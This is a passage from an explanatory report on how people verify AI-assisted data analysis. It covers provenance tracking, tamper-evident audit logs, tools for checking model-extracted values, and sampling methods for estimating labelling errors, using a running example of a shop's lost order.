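*Detangler*, by Shrestha, Chopra and colleagues, describes a tool that summarises the data at each step of a program in R, another language for data analysis. The tool shows the table's size beside each line of code and colours the line grey for no change, blue for an internal change such as grouping, yellow for a visible change and red for an error. The user can click a line to see the table at that point, with the number of missing and distinct values in each column.

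Eighteen data scientists used Detangler to debug code that people had written. One, working on ratings of a TV show, noticed that the number of seasons had fallen from 45 to 43. They went back to the step before a filter and saw that some episodes had no rating. The filter had removed those episodes, which eliminated two whole seasons. The drop in distinct seasons raised suspicion; a lower row count would not have, because filters are expected to remove rows. Everyone in the study used Detangler, so the study cannot show whether people would have found fewer errors without it.

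*Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) describes a similar workspace for an AI agent. The agent builds the analysis as a diagram of connected operations. BobFlow keeps the result of each operation and saves a version of the diagram after every action.

In one BobFlow example, an analyst asks for the average rating of films in each genre. The agent joins the film and ratings tables, finds many blank ratings and adds a step to remove them. The analyst opens the joined table, sees that about 20% of the ratings are blank, and follows the diagram forwards to the step that removes them. The analyst tells the agent to treat blank ratings as zero instead. BobFlow starts a new branch from the saved version, and the average ratings fall by 0.6.

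The display showed a choice that the agent had made for the analyst, but not whether that choice was right. An unrated film is different from one rated zero, so many analysts would have kept the agent's version.

Bai and colleagues have not tested BobFlow with users. They found that the agent solved 76.9% of 104 data science tasks, while an agent that wrote ordinary scripts with the same model, GPT-5 mini, solved 63.5%. These results measure how well the agents did the tasks, not how well people check their work.

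### When there are too many steps

Showing more states gives people more places to find an error, but also more to look through. In the Detangler study, seven of the 18 participants spent time on columns irrelevant to their task because warnings about missing values caught their attention. Others forgot to open the column summaries, including one who called them "very useful". Gu and colleagues also found that their analysts didn't always study the tables on screen.

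Long-running agents make the problem worse because they may follow several lines of analysis at once. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) displays such work as a timeline of plans and findings, with lines tracing which columns each one used. The researchers concluded that summaries of this kind support oversight better than a complete record of low-level activity. The 12 students who tried AdaLens rated its usability at 87 out of 100 on average, but the study had no comparison version and did not measure whether they caught errors. Two of the students said they still had to keep up with the agent. A data analyst who tried it on his own data said that "it becomes easy to get lost in the middle".

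Row counts are easier to keep in view than tables. An analysis with 30 steps produces 30 tables, which few people will read, but its 30 row counts fit in a single column. A tool could highlight only the surprising counts, such as those where a join loses or adds rows, and could pause there or run an automatic test. The full tables would still need to be available. The owner can see from the fall from six rows to five that an order is missing, but has to compare the order numbers before and after the join to find that it is order 4.

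## What does a provenance record show?

A provenance record links each result to what produced it. Software can use these links to compare order numbers across 6,000 orders, which few people would do by hand. Database researchers defined the links long before language models wrote queries, and their definitions help explain why the shop's owner could study a complete record of the £550 and still not learn about order 4.

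### Why, where and how

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished two kinds of provenance for the result of a database query. Why-provenance identifies the source data that influenced whether something is in the result. Where-provenance identifies where a value came from. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added how-provenance, which records how the query combined the source rows.

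In the shop example, we can label the orders o1 to o6 and the customer rows c1 to c3. If the owner first asks only which regions had any orders, the faulty join still gives the right two rows, "North" and "South".

The why-provenance of "North" is a set of witnesses. Each witness is a combination of source rows that is enough to put "North" in the result. The three witnesses are {o1, c1}, {o3, c1} and {o6, c3}. If the owner deleted orders 1 and 3, "North" would stay in the result because of order 6.

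The where-provenance of "North" is the region cells in customer rows c1 and c3, because the query copied the value from there. Where-provenance covers only copied values. The £200 beside order 1 in the joined table has a source cell, but the £550 in the final result has none, because the program calculated it.

The how-provenance of "North" is an expression:

o1·c1 + o3·c1 + o6·c3

The dot means that the query used two rows together, as in a join, and the plus sign separates alternative ways of reaching the same result. Here the expression lists the same combinations as the why-provenance, but it contains more information when a query uses a row repeatedly. If the script had accidentally appended the orders table to itself before the join, the three witnesses would be the same, because a set does not include repeats. The how-provenance would become 2·o1·c1 + 2·o3·c1 + 2·o6·c3, where each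 2 shows the duplication.

Two queries that always give the same result can have different provenance. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) gives the example of a travel database that lists the company name "HarborCruz" in both a table of agencies and a table of tours. A query that copies the name from the agencies table gives the same output as one that copies it from the tours table, but the where-provenance differs. If an AI system writes new code for the shop's report each month, the provenance records may therefore differ from month to month even when nothing is wrong.

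### From rows to a total

The expression above explains why "North" is in the result, but not why its total is £550. One way to cover totals would be to store the answer for every possible set of deleted rows. That takes eight answers for three contributing orders, and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, avoided this by attaching a label to each amount. In their notation, the North total is:

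(o1·c1)⊗200 + (o3·c1)⊗100 + (o6·c3)⊗250

The symbol ⊗ pairs an amount with the rows it depends on. Replacing each label with the number of copies of that row turns the expression into ordinary arithmetic. With one copy of each row, the total is 200 + 100 + 250 = £550.

The owner can also use it to work out how the total would change under different assumptions, without running the query again. If C01 were a test account, setting c1 to 0 would remove the first two terms and leave £250. If the script had duplicated every row in the orders table, each order label would equal 2 and the total would be £1,100.

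Later steps can depend on a total. Suppose the next step keeps only regions with sales above £600. The North should be kept, with sales of £800, but a total of £550 excludes it. Amsterdamer and colleagues handle such steps by storing the comparison itself in the record, which preserves the link to the underlying orders.

### Tracing backwards and forwards

Backward tracing starts from a result and follows the links to its sources. From the North's £550, it leads to orders 1, 3 and 6 and to customers C01 and C03. The South's £200 is (o2·c2)⊗150 + (o5·c2)⊗50, which leads to orders 2 and 5 and to customer C02. Neither expression contains the label o4, so neither trace leads to order 4. The owner could look up the five traced orders, find every amount and region correct, and conclude that the totals are sound without having checked order 4.

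Forward tracing starts from the inputs. Cheney and colleagues describe it as putting a different label on each part of the input and seeing where the labels end up. The table shows the result for the original code and for the version with a left join.

| Input | Original code | With a left join |
|---|---|---|
| Orders 1, 3 and 6 | Reach the North total | Reach the North total |
| Orders 2 and 5 | Reach the South total | Reach the South total |
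| Order 4 | Stops at the join | Stops at the grouping |

A forward trace identifies both the lost order and the step that lost it, unlike a row count or a total. Software could run the trace for every order and report only the exceptions, for example "Order 4 (£250) stopped at the join".

Filters are meant to drop rows, so a useful report would list rows lost at filters separately from rows lost at joins that were only meant to add a column. Forward tracing also can't find an order that was missing from the original file, or one with the wrong amount.

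Tools can collect the links in two ways. In the eager approach, the query carries the labels with the data as it runs, which takes extra time and storage. In the lazy approach, software works out the links later, when someone asks for them, from the source data, the result and the code. This adds nothing to the query's running time, but it fails if the source data is no longer available. If an agent had overwritten the shop's orders table, only a record made at the time could lead back to the original rows.

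*Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) describes a tool that builds before-and-after views from the provenance record, so users don't have to read the labels or write queries about them. Users pick an operation and a column, then compare the column's summary statistics, spread of values and, if they want, individual values before and after the operation.

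### A common format for records

Different programs need a shared vocabulary to exchange provenance. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published one in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three core types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a particular version of a table.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. The join is an activity.
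- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term is broader here than in "AI agent".

In a simplified form of W3C's notation, the record of the shop's report might include these lines:

```
used(join, orders)
used(join, customers)
wasGeneratedBy(joined, join)
used(grouping, joined)
wasGeneratedBy(totals, grouping)
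wasDerivedFrom(totals, orders)
wasAssociatedWith(join, ai_system, script)
actedOnBehalfOf(ai_system, owner)
```

The seventh line records the script as the "plan", W3C's term for the steps an agent intended to follow. The last line records delegation. Under W3C's definition, whoever delegates work keeps some responsibility for its outcome, so the owner can't use the record to pass all the blame to the AI system.

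Every line would be true of both the faulty report and a correct one. The totals do derive from the orders table, just not from all of it. W3C compares this kind of gap to a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Order 4 is like that paint, and a record will show this only if it lists each order as a separate entity. W3C's format allows that level of detail but leaves the choice to whoever designs the system.

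The format also doesn't guarantee that a record is true. According to the documentation for prov, a Python library that creates these records, PROV captures someone's account of what happened. Two people can record conflicting accounts of the same event, and both are valid.

### What an AI step adds to the record

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the W3C format to cover AI agents. It records each call to a model as an activity and links it to the prompt, the response and the model, along with the model's provider and settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. It also links the call to any later step that relied on the response. The developer collects these details by wrapping the model call in a few lines of code that copy them into a database.

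The researchers demonstrated the method on a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. After each layer, an agent built on GPT-4o chooses how to control the printer for the next one. Each choice affects those that follow, so one bad decision could affect thousands of layers. An engineer could trace a flaw back to the prompt and sensor data, or a bad decision forward to the layers it affected. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the demonstration did not test whether engineers found faults faster.

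For the shop's report, a useful record of the AI's part would contain at least four things:

- The prompt, which would confirm that the owner never asked the system to drop unmatched orders.
- The exact version of the model and its settings, because a provider can update a model without changing its name.
- The code that ran and the version of pandas. The line depends on two default settings, and a record of the code alone does not fix what those defaults were.
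- Any approval, including who gave it and what they had on screen. Approving two totals is weaker evidence of a check than approving them after opening the joined table.

Souza and colleagues' format can record the versions of a model and its tools, but the first version of their software records only the agent's name and ID. When a model processes data row by row, the system has to save each response as it is produced, because a second run may not reproduce it.

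### Making later changes detectable

A record is less useful as evidence if someone can quietly edit it afterwards. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, presents a small Python library that makes such edits detectable. It stores the work as a sequence of events of six types. The shop's report needs five of them:

| Event | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source | The orders table |
| 2 | Source | The customers table |
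| 3 | Inference | The model writes the pandas code |
| 4 | Transformation | The join and the grouping |
| 5 | Decision | "North £550, South £200" |
| 6 | Attestation | The owner approves the report |

The sixth type, retrieval, covers selecting documents to answer a question. Each event records the person, model or program responsible and links to the events it depends on. A reviewer can follow these links back from the decision and list, in order, every event that led to it.

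The protection comes from hashes. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different one. AuditWeave uses a standard function called SHA-256 and includes each event's fingerprint in the next:

hash of event *n* = SHA-256(content of event *n*, position *n*, hash of event *n* − 1)

Suppose someone discovers the missing order after the report has gone out and changes event 5 to "North £800" to hide the mistake. When a reviewer recalculates the hashes, the one for event 5 no longer matches the stored value. Whoever made the change could replace that stored value too, but event 6 would still contain the old hash of event 5, so the mismatch would appear there instead.

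Nakrani tested four kinds of tampering: editing events, deleting them, inserting forged ones and reordering them. The library detected all 2,000 random changes, as expected from the mathematics. Recording an event took about 22 millionths of a second, and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. This overhead is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

Someone who controls the stored file can still defeat the method by recalculating every hash from the altered event onwards. To prevent this, the owner would have to store the latest hash where that person cannot change it, such as with an independent timestamping service. Nakrani leaves this to future work.

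AuditWeave can also store a file's hash instead of its contents. This suits confidential data, because a reviewer who has the file can confirm that it is the one the system used. But nobody can recover the data from its hash. If the shop kept only the hash of the orders table and then corrected "C03 " in the original, the shop could prove that the file had changed but not what it used to contain.

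The library doesn't check whether the events were accurate when the system recorded them, or whether the work was right. It would protect the incorrect £550 as securely as the correct £800. In Nakrani's example, the links run from a file to an aggregation to a conclusion, with no links between individual rows. At that level of detail, the shop's chain would pass every check but show no sign of the lost order.

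### How much weight each link can bear

Wider research on AI agents has given little attention to protecting records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found few reports of records that reveal tampering. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tested the whole chain of provenance. Their survey followed citations from 15 starting works, so it may have missed systems outside that network.

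The most useful part of the survey explains where links come from. Software creates the most reliable ones as the work happens, such as the link between the join and the orders table. People or models infer others afterwards, such as the claim that the stray space caused the shortfall. Removing the space and running the code again would confirm that claim if the North's total rose to £800. An agent may also declare a link itself, for example by stating that it used all six orders. These links are the weakest, because an agent can cite something it did not use.

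More detailed logging does not remove the need for inference. A log can show that one step followed another, but not that the result would have been different if a step had been left out. Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers of auditable agents to log each step and put the rest of their effort into ways to replay the work and a consistent procedure for judging whether the evidence supports each claim. Replaying generated code takes little effort if someone has kept the code, the inputs and the software versions.

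### Legal duties to keep records

Some organisations must keep records of this kind by law. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Other articles require the companies that provide or use the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

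The EU has postponed Article 12, along with Article 14 on human oversight, so it will not apply before December 2027. Article 12 specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the data that led to a match and the people who verified it. It does not require other systems to record what happened to each row. Like Article 14, it would not cover the shop's sales report.

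The US rule 21 CFR Part 11 deals more directly with changes to data. It covers electronic records that companies must keep or submit under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such as data from drug trials. Since 1997 it has required secure audit trails that record the date and time when an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier information, and companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. In 2003 the FDA said in guidance that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit trail requirement, but companies still have to meet the record-keeping requirements in the FDA's other rules.

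Part 11 refers to the actions of an "operator", but when an agent works under someone's login, the audit trail may name only that person. Google Sheets similarly attributes text written by its =AI() function to the user. A company that wants to know whether the person or the agent made a change would need to record the agent separately.

An audit trail of this kind might not expose the shop's error either. The join created a new table without order 4 but left the order in the orders table, so the trail would show the creation of a report and no deletion. Nakrani makes the related point that a library such as AuditWeave does not establish compliance by itself, and leaves that judgement to auditors and lawyers.

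### Do provenance displays help people find errors?

A provenance record helps only if somebody reads it or a program checks it. The evidence that provenance displays help people understand a transformation is stronger than the evidence that they help people find mistakes in it.

SOMNUS is a tool that draws a small picture of what each line of a script does to a table, then connects the pictures to show which tables came from which. In *Visualizing the Scripts of Data Wrangling with SOMNUS* (2022), 20 people who could program but had never used the language R answered multiple-choice questions about R scripts. They got 85% right on the questions that came with pictures and 61% on those that came with written descriptions.

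The scores were 75% and 44% on the half of the questions about single functions, which implies about 95% and 78% on the half about links between tables. One participant knew from the text that a function performed a left join, but added, "I do not know exactly how left join works." The pictures also could not show whether a row had to meet both conditions of a two-condition filter or only one. Nobody in the study had to find an error, so the scores measure only comprehension.

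*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a study closer to this question, in which about 90 people judged a chatbot's statements about data. Some saw citations that linked each claim to the analysis behind it, while others saw code or no explanation. The researchers planted errors in four statements. In some, the chatbot misdescribed the result of correct code. In others, the code lacked a filter, so the claim followed from a faulty calculation.

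Participants tended to see statements as more accurate when they came with citations. The researchers had expected the opposite for wrong statements, because the display marked inconsistencies in red. The added trust helps when a statement is right, but a link to real code can also make a wrong one look well supported. A missing filter is especially hard to expose with citations because the claim matches the code. The shop's £550 has the same problem, since every link behind it is genuine.

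*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) covers provenance for answers drawn from text. Eight people rated this provenance 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, but the rating does not measure how many errors they found. None of these three studies asked people to use a forward trace to find a missing row, which is the task where a provenance record should have the clearest advantage over looking at the result.

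## What can be checked when the model leaves no code?

A language model that assigns the shop's orders to regions one by one may correctly put order 4 in the North, despite the stray space, but mislabel order 3 as "South". The North's total is then £700 instead of £800, and the South's is £300 instead of £200. There is no code to read, and checking the row count and overall total doesn't reveal the error, because all six orders are still there and the amounts still add up to £1,000.

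The owner can check all six orders by hand, but with thousands of rows or long documents, they need a way to decide what to check.

### Why there is no rule to read

People use row-by-row model processing to extract values from text, such as the refund requested in an email, to label items, and to clean values that follow no regular pattern. *PROBE* (2026) defines a filter of this kind. If T is the table, φ is a condition in English and y(t) is the model's label for row t (1 for yes, 0 for no), then:

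filtered table = { t in T : y(t) = 1 }

An ordinary filter's condition is a formula such as "amount ≥ 200", which gives the same result whoever applies it. When a model does the filtering, the condition is met whenever the model outputs "yes", even if that answer is wrong.

Suppose the shop also has 20,000 customer messages, and the owner asks a model to mark the complaints. "The parcel was late, but I love the lamp" could count as a complaint or not, and the model may treat two similar messages differently. The model decides by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers, and nobody can read a rule about late parcels from that arithmetic.

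The owner could ask a model to write such a rule as code, then compare the code's labels with the row-by-row labels. When Dong and Wang did this for 100 filter requests, the two agreed 91% of the time on average, and the code kept about 89% of the rows that the model had kept. They had no human-checked answers for this test, so the figures measure how well the code imitated the model, not how often either was right. At 91% agreement, the two methods would differ on about 1,800 of the shop's messages. One method must be wrong on each of these, so they are a good place to look for errors.

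### Finding the passage behind an answer

When a model extracts a value from a long document, the reviewer's main problem is finding the text that supports it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, by Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, presents BLIP, a tool that searches for a short passage from which the model gives the same answer.

The main example comes from a project to build a statewide database of police use of force. Journalists want the names of the officers who used force in more than 3,500 cases, whose records run to over 1.5 million pages. In one case, the model GPT-4o mini read a 35-page document and returned one officer's name. The journalists often read the whole document to confirm such an answer. An engineer on the project wrote a search for words such as "Officer" and "Captain". The search made the review seven times faster, but it flagged many irrelevant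 passages and missed relevant ones.

A simpler approach is to ask the model which sentences it used. Lin and colleagues tested this on 2,500 pairs of questions and documents, including scientific papers, legal contracts and medical texts. They gave each model the question, its answer and the numbered sentences, and asked which sentences had contributed. They then asked the question again, supplying only those sentences. GPT-4o mini gave the original answer again in 65% of cases, GPT-4o in 74% and Gemini 2 Flash in 53%. Current models would probably do better, but the test is still useful for any citation a model supplies.

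BLIP makes this test part of its definition of provenance. Let T be the text, Q the question, and A = L(T, Q) the answer that model L gives after reading all of T. Let P be some of the sentences of T in their original order. P is a verifiable provenance if

I(L(P, Q), A) = True

where I tests whether two answers are equivalent. For something like a ZIP code, I can require an exact match. For other answers, a model judges whether two wordings, such as "2012" and "year 2012", mean the same. Judges of this kind were right about 94% of the time on 2,000 labelled pairs of sentences.

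The whole document always meets this definition, so a second one rules out unnecessary sentences. P is minimal if, for every sentence s in P,

I(L(P without s, Q), A) = False

A passage is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the model's answer. A minimal passage is not always the shortest possible. Suppose a text has four sentences, and the model gives its original answer from sentence 1 alone or from sentences 1, 2 and 3 together, but not from any other selection short of the full text. The set of three is minimal because removing any one sentence changes the answer, even though sentence 1 alone would have been enough. Such cases were rare in tests, at about 1% to 3% on average for each of the three models.

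### How BLIP searches

Trying every selection from a text of *n* sentences would take 2ⁿ tests. Removing sentences one at a time from the full text is slow too. On scientific papers, it took more than two hours per question and cost over 100 times as much as the original answer. BLIP saves time by discarding most of the text first:

1. It divides the text into 20 equal blocks and ranks them by how relevant they seem to the question and answer.
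2. It asks the question again using only the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the original answer comes back. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search, which halves the range of possibilities with each test.
3. It removes sentences from the end of the remaining passage. If the answer survives, the sentence stays out. In passages of ten or more sentences, BLIP tries removing one sentence, then two, then four, and goes back to one when the answer changes.
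4. It repeats the third step until a full pass removes nothing.

Across five collections of documents, the recommended version returned passages that averaged 3% to 11% of the text, or roughly one to four pages of a 35-page document. The search took 4 to 10 seconds on average and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the original question, so an answer with its passage costs a little over twice as much as an answer alone.

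BLIP's passages reproduced the answer every time, because BLIP is designed to keep only passages that pass the test used to score them. A more informative test used questions about tables, where the researchers knew which rows held the evidence. BLIP's selection always included all of those rows, and it matched them exactly for 96% to 100% of the questions. When the three models named the rows themselves, they matched exactly for 58% to 83%.

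### A passage can reproduce a false answer

Even if a passage alone leads the model to the same answer as the full document, the answer may not be true. If the model misreads a sentence in the full document, it may well misread that sentence in the passage too and give the same wrong answer. Lin and colleagues accept that no passage can properly support a wrong answer.

The passage BLIP returns may be irrelevant even when the answer is right. In one example, the question is when a scientific paper came out, and a passage from the reference list gives the correct year, but for a different paper. Only a person can tell that this passage doesn't support the answer, so BLIP can also return several passages for the reader to compare. Asking for up to five passages raised the cost of the search from about 1.3 times to 1.8 times that of the original question.

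Calculations cause a similar problem. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, which is also the average of 3 alone. BLIP could therefore return only "3" as the evidence and leave out the other four numbers someone would need to check the calculation.

Omissions are the most serious gap for the journalists. If a document named two officers who used force and the model returned only one, someone checking the answer against a passage about that officer would not see that the other was missing.

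The eight people who tried BLIP also saw passages a search tool had picked for their similarity to the question. They judged that BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the search tool's. One BLIP passage mentioned a "reporting officer" without making clear whether he had used force. Without a passage, participants typically ran about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches.

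Lin and colleagues also estimate that BLIP reduces the reader's work to between 3% and 12% of each document. They calculated this from the length of the passages, without timing anyone. The estimate holds only if the reader doesn't need to look elsewhere.

### Checking a table against its source text

Some extracted values should be exact copies of text in the source, and ordinary software can check those. *TEN* (Mehrotra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for tables that have lost their layout, as often happens when someone copies one from a PDF. A model has to infer where the column boundaries were, and its answer may differ each time. In one example, two runs on the same list of baseball tickets produced one table with seven columns and another with five, and the five-column table also cut short a description of the seats.

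TEN has a model draft the table and then applies fixed rules to the draft. The rules look for signs of damage, such as:

- text in a column of numbers
- two values in one cell, such as "102, 205"
- a number split at its comma, so that "12,345" becomes "12" and "345"
- a bracket that opens but never closes.

The checker also compares the table with the source text. If S is the number of letters and digits in the source and U is the number that do not appear in the table, then:

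coverage = 1 − U/S

Low coverage suggests that the model left something out. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the average share of each cell's content that has no match in the source, and a high rate suggests that the model made something up. Another model turns the checker's findings into advice, and the first model redoes the table. This repeats until the table passes or the process reaches its limit on attempts.

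The rules and the advice worked much better together than separately. Of the tables from scientific papers, TEN reproduced 17% exactly with no feedback, 21% with the rules alone, 23% with a model's advice alone and 62% with both. Of the tables from company reports, it reproduced only 22% exactly with both. These results came from GPT-4o, and newer models would probably score higher.

Rules like these cannot detect whether a value is in the right place. If a model copied the shop's orders but swapped the amounts of orders 1 and 2, every character would still match the source and the column would still contain only amounts, but the North's total would be £750 and the South's £250. The two comparisons with the source also don't work for judgements, because a label such as "complaint" may not appear in the message.

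Mehrotra and colleagues asked 21 spreadsheet users to check and correct TEN's versions of 20 financial tables. Reviewers saw two versions of each table in random order, one from TEN's usual prompt, which tells the model to work out the table's structure first, and one from a general instruction to think step by step. Three people reviewed each table, which gave 60 comparisons.

| Average rating (out of 7) | Structure-first prompt | Step-by-step prompt | p-value |
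|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.97 | 4.30 | 0.02 |
| Ease of verifying | 5.45 | 5.30 | 0.51 |
| Ease of fixing | 5.68 | 5.25 | 0.08 |

The paper's abstract describes the first version as "consistently preferred for ease of verification and correction", but the differences in ease of verification and ease of correction were not statistically significant. The two versions tended to have different faults. Participants had to add missing data to 42 of the 60 step-by-step tables and 17 of the structure-first ones. They had to realign cells in 28 of the step-by-step tables and 40 of the structure-first ones.

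The study can't show how many errors people would find in practice, because participants had the correct table in front of them and the researcher gave a hint when they missed an important error. It also didn't test the rule-based checker, because the two versions differed only in the prompt.

### Inspecting many outputs at once

When a model has processed hundreds of documents, a person first has to notice that something is wrong. Shankar, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler*, present a workspace for this. They illustrate it with an analyst who has 87 transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients and wants to know how comfortable the patients felt:

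1. The analyst asks the model to rate each patient's discomfort as low, medium or high, and tries the prompt on ten transcripts.
2. DocWrangler puts the results in a table, with a small chart of the values at the top of each column. Almost all the ratings are medium or high. The analyst reads a few of the model's descriptions and finds that it has rated physical symptoms instead of how at ease the patients were.
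3. The analyst attaches a note to one of the results, explaining that the rating should be about behaviour.
4. A model uses the note to rewrite the prompt. DocWrangler highlights the changes, and the analyst can edit them.
5. The analyst runs the new prompt, and many of the ratings are now low.

An icon beside each row also opens the exact prompt that produced it. The revised prompt is the closest thing this method has to a readable rule, but the model may not follow it in every row.

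Ten people then used DocWrangler for an hour each. None read through the documents before writing a prompt, and they often worked out what they wanted only after seeing results. Six turned open-ended questions into categories that were easier to check. One of the six asked whether each patient trusted the doctor, and the chart showed that the model had answered "true" every time. The answers varied on a five-point scale. A chart can therefore show that the model gives every document the same label, but a believable spread of labels does not mean that any particular one is right.

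Participants found two errors that show the limits of comparing an output with its source. In one, the model had listed "muscle aches" as a patient's symptom, but the words occurred only in the doctor's question. In the other, the model had accurately copied a drug dose of 200g from a transcript that should have said 200mg. Three participants asked for a link from each output to the source passage it came from. A link would help a reader catch the first error, but only someone who knew about drug doses would question the 200g.

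Shankar and colleagues also put DocWrangler online and recorded more than 1,500 runs over two months. People asked for a rewritten prompt 150 times, and over half the time they had made no notes. They often used the feature to turn a vague request into a detailed one before finding any fault in the results. Neither part of the research measured how many errors people found or compared DocWrangler with another tool.

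### How many rows to check

Shankar and colleagues used DocWrangler itself to analyse the records from the online version, and checked 50 of the results by hand. If all 50 had been right, the error rate across all the results could still have been about 6%.

This figure comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the true share of wrong rows. If someone picks *n* rows at random, the probability that none of them is wrong is

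(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the shop's 20,000 messages, the bound works out as follows:

| Random rows checked, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong labels still possible |
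|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | About 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 20 |

If 200 labels were wrong, a sample of 300 rows would miss all of them about one time in twenty. An owner who finds no errors in 300 rows can therefore treat 200 as a likely upper limit on the number of wrong labels, though there may be none. At 20 seconds per message, checking 300 takes an hour and 40 minutes, and lowering the limit to 20 takes ten times as long.

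The size of the table hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. If the shop had only 600 messages and the owner checked 300, the 3/*n* rule would allow six wrong labels. The true bound is four, because any remaining errors can only be in the 300 messages the owner hasn't checked. *Evergreen* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims about large collections such as customer reviews, uses the total number of rows to turn an estimated proportion into a count and to narrow the range to allow for rows already sampled. However, a model labels the rows in that system, so the sample estimates how the model would label the rest, not how many of its labels are correct.

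If the owner finds errors, the 3/*n* rule no longer applies. With six wrong labels in 300, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%. The 95% range is about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 150 to 860 of the 20,000 messages.

The calculation assumes that the owner picks the messages at random rather than taking the first 300, which might all come from the same month. It also assumes that the owner recognises every wrong label in the sample. An owner who notices only 80% of them would have to raise the bound from 200 wrong labels to 250. Labelling the sampled messages before looking at the model's labels would help, because the owner could not simply agree with them.

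### When the errors are in one small group

A low overall error rate can hide a high one among a few customers. Suppose 200 of the shop's messages are in Welsh and the model mislabels half of them. If it labels everything else correctly, the overall error rate is only 0.5%. A random sample of 300 messages would contain about three in Welsh, and would have a 22% chance of including none of the mislabelled ones. If the sample contained three Welsh messages, all correctly labelled, the upper bound on the error rate for Welsh messages would still be 63%.

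A stratified sample avoids this by dividing the rows into groups and drawing at random from each. The owner could check 60 Welsh messages and 240 others. If half the Welsh labels were wrong, the owner would almost certainly find an error within the first ten. If all 60 were right, the error rate for the group would probably be below 5%.

This works only for groups that the owner can identify in advance. The owner can group messages by language, length or date, or by whether a model and a generated program disagree on them. Grouping by the model's own label is also useful, because any complaints it missed are among the messages it labeled as something else.

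### Correcting a total without correcting every row

A checked sample can also improve a total calculated from the model's labels. For each group of N rows, the correction is:

corrected total = model's total + N × average of (human value − model's value)

Suppose the model marks 2,000 messages as complaints and 18,000 as other. The owner checks 150 random messages from each group and scores each one 1 if it is a complaint and 0 if it is not.

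| Model's label | Messages | Wrong labels in 150 | Average difference | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 2,000 | 15 | −0.10 | −200 |
| Other | 18,000 | 3 | +0.02 | +360 |

The corrected estimate is 2,000 − 200 + 360 = 2,160 complaints. The model's count is only 160 below this, even though an estimated 560 of its labels are wrong, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. The model correctly labelled an estimated 1,800 of the 2,160 complaints, or 83%.

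The estimate has a 95% range of about 415 either way, which is approximate because it depends heavily on the three missed complaints in the sample. The range includes the model's original count of 2,000, so the sample doesn't prove that the count was too low. Most of the uncertainty comes from the larger group, so the range would shrink to about 350 either way if the owner checked 50 messages marked as complaints and 250 of the others.

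The method does not require the model to be accurate. If the sample is random and the owner's labels are right, the correction does not tend to be too high or too low. A more accurate model narrows the range because more of the differences are zero. If the owner ignored the model's labels and estimated the number of complaints from 300 random messages, the range would be about 700 either way.

The same formula works for amounts of money, such as the refunds customers request, but it corrects only the total. About 360 complaints would still be among the 18,000 messages marked as "other", and an owner who wanted to answer every complaint would have to find them.

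## When and how should the user step in?

The shop's owner can step in before an AI agent starts, at a pause between two steps, while a long job is running, or after the agent has finished. An early correction takes little effort because little work depends on the mistake yet, but the owner also knows less then about what could go wrong. The table shows what it would take to rescue order 4 at each point.

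| When | What the owner could do | What they would have to know or notice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Add "list any order that matches no customer" to the plan | Some customer IDs might not match |
| At a pause after the join | Tell the agent to strip stray spaces and repeat the join | The joined table has five rows instead of six |
| During a long run | Stop the parts of the analysis that use the joined table | The agent is building on incomplete data |
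| Afterwards | Correct the join and run the later steps again | The two totals come to £750 instead of £1,000 |

### Editing the assumptions or the steps

Kazemitabaar and colleagues watched 15 people lose track of long conversations with ChatGPT, then built two tools that let users edit an AI's assumptions directly instead of writing another prompt.

The first, Phasewise, puts most of the decisions at the start. It divides the whole task into three phases, and the user can edit each one before going on to the next:

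1. **Assumptions.** The model picks the columns it considers relevant and lists what it assumes about each, such as its units or data type. It also lists what it assumes about the output. The user can correct these, add a column, or open a summary of a column's values.
2. **Plan.** The model writes the steps in English, including some optional ones that the user can tick.
3. **Code.** The model writes and runs code for the whole task. The user can edit the code and open the tables it produced.

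The second tool, Stepwise, spreads the decisions over several steps. The model proposes one small goal, such as cleaning a column, and lists each of its assumptions with the action it plans to take. After the user edits these, the model writes and runs code for that goal only, then proposes the next one.

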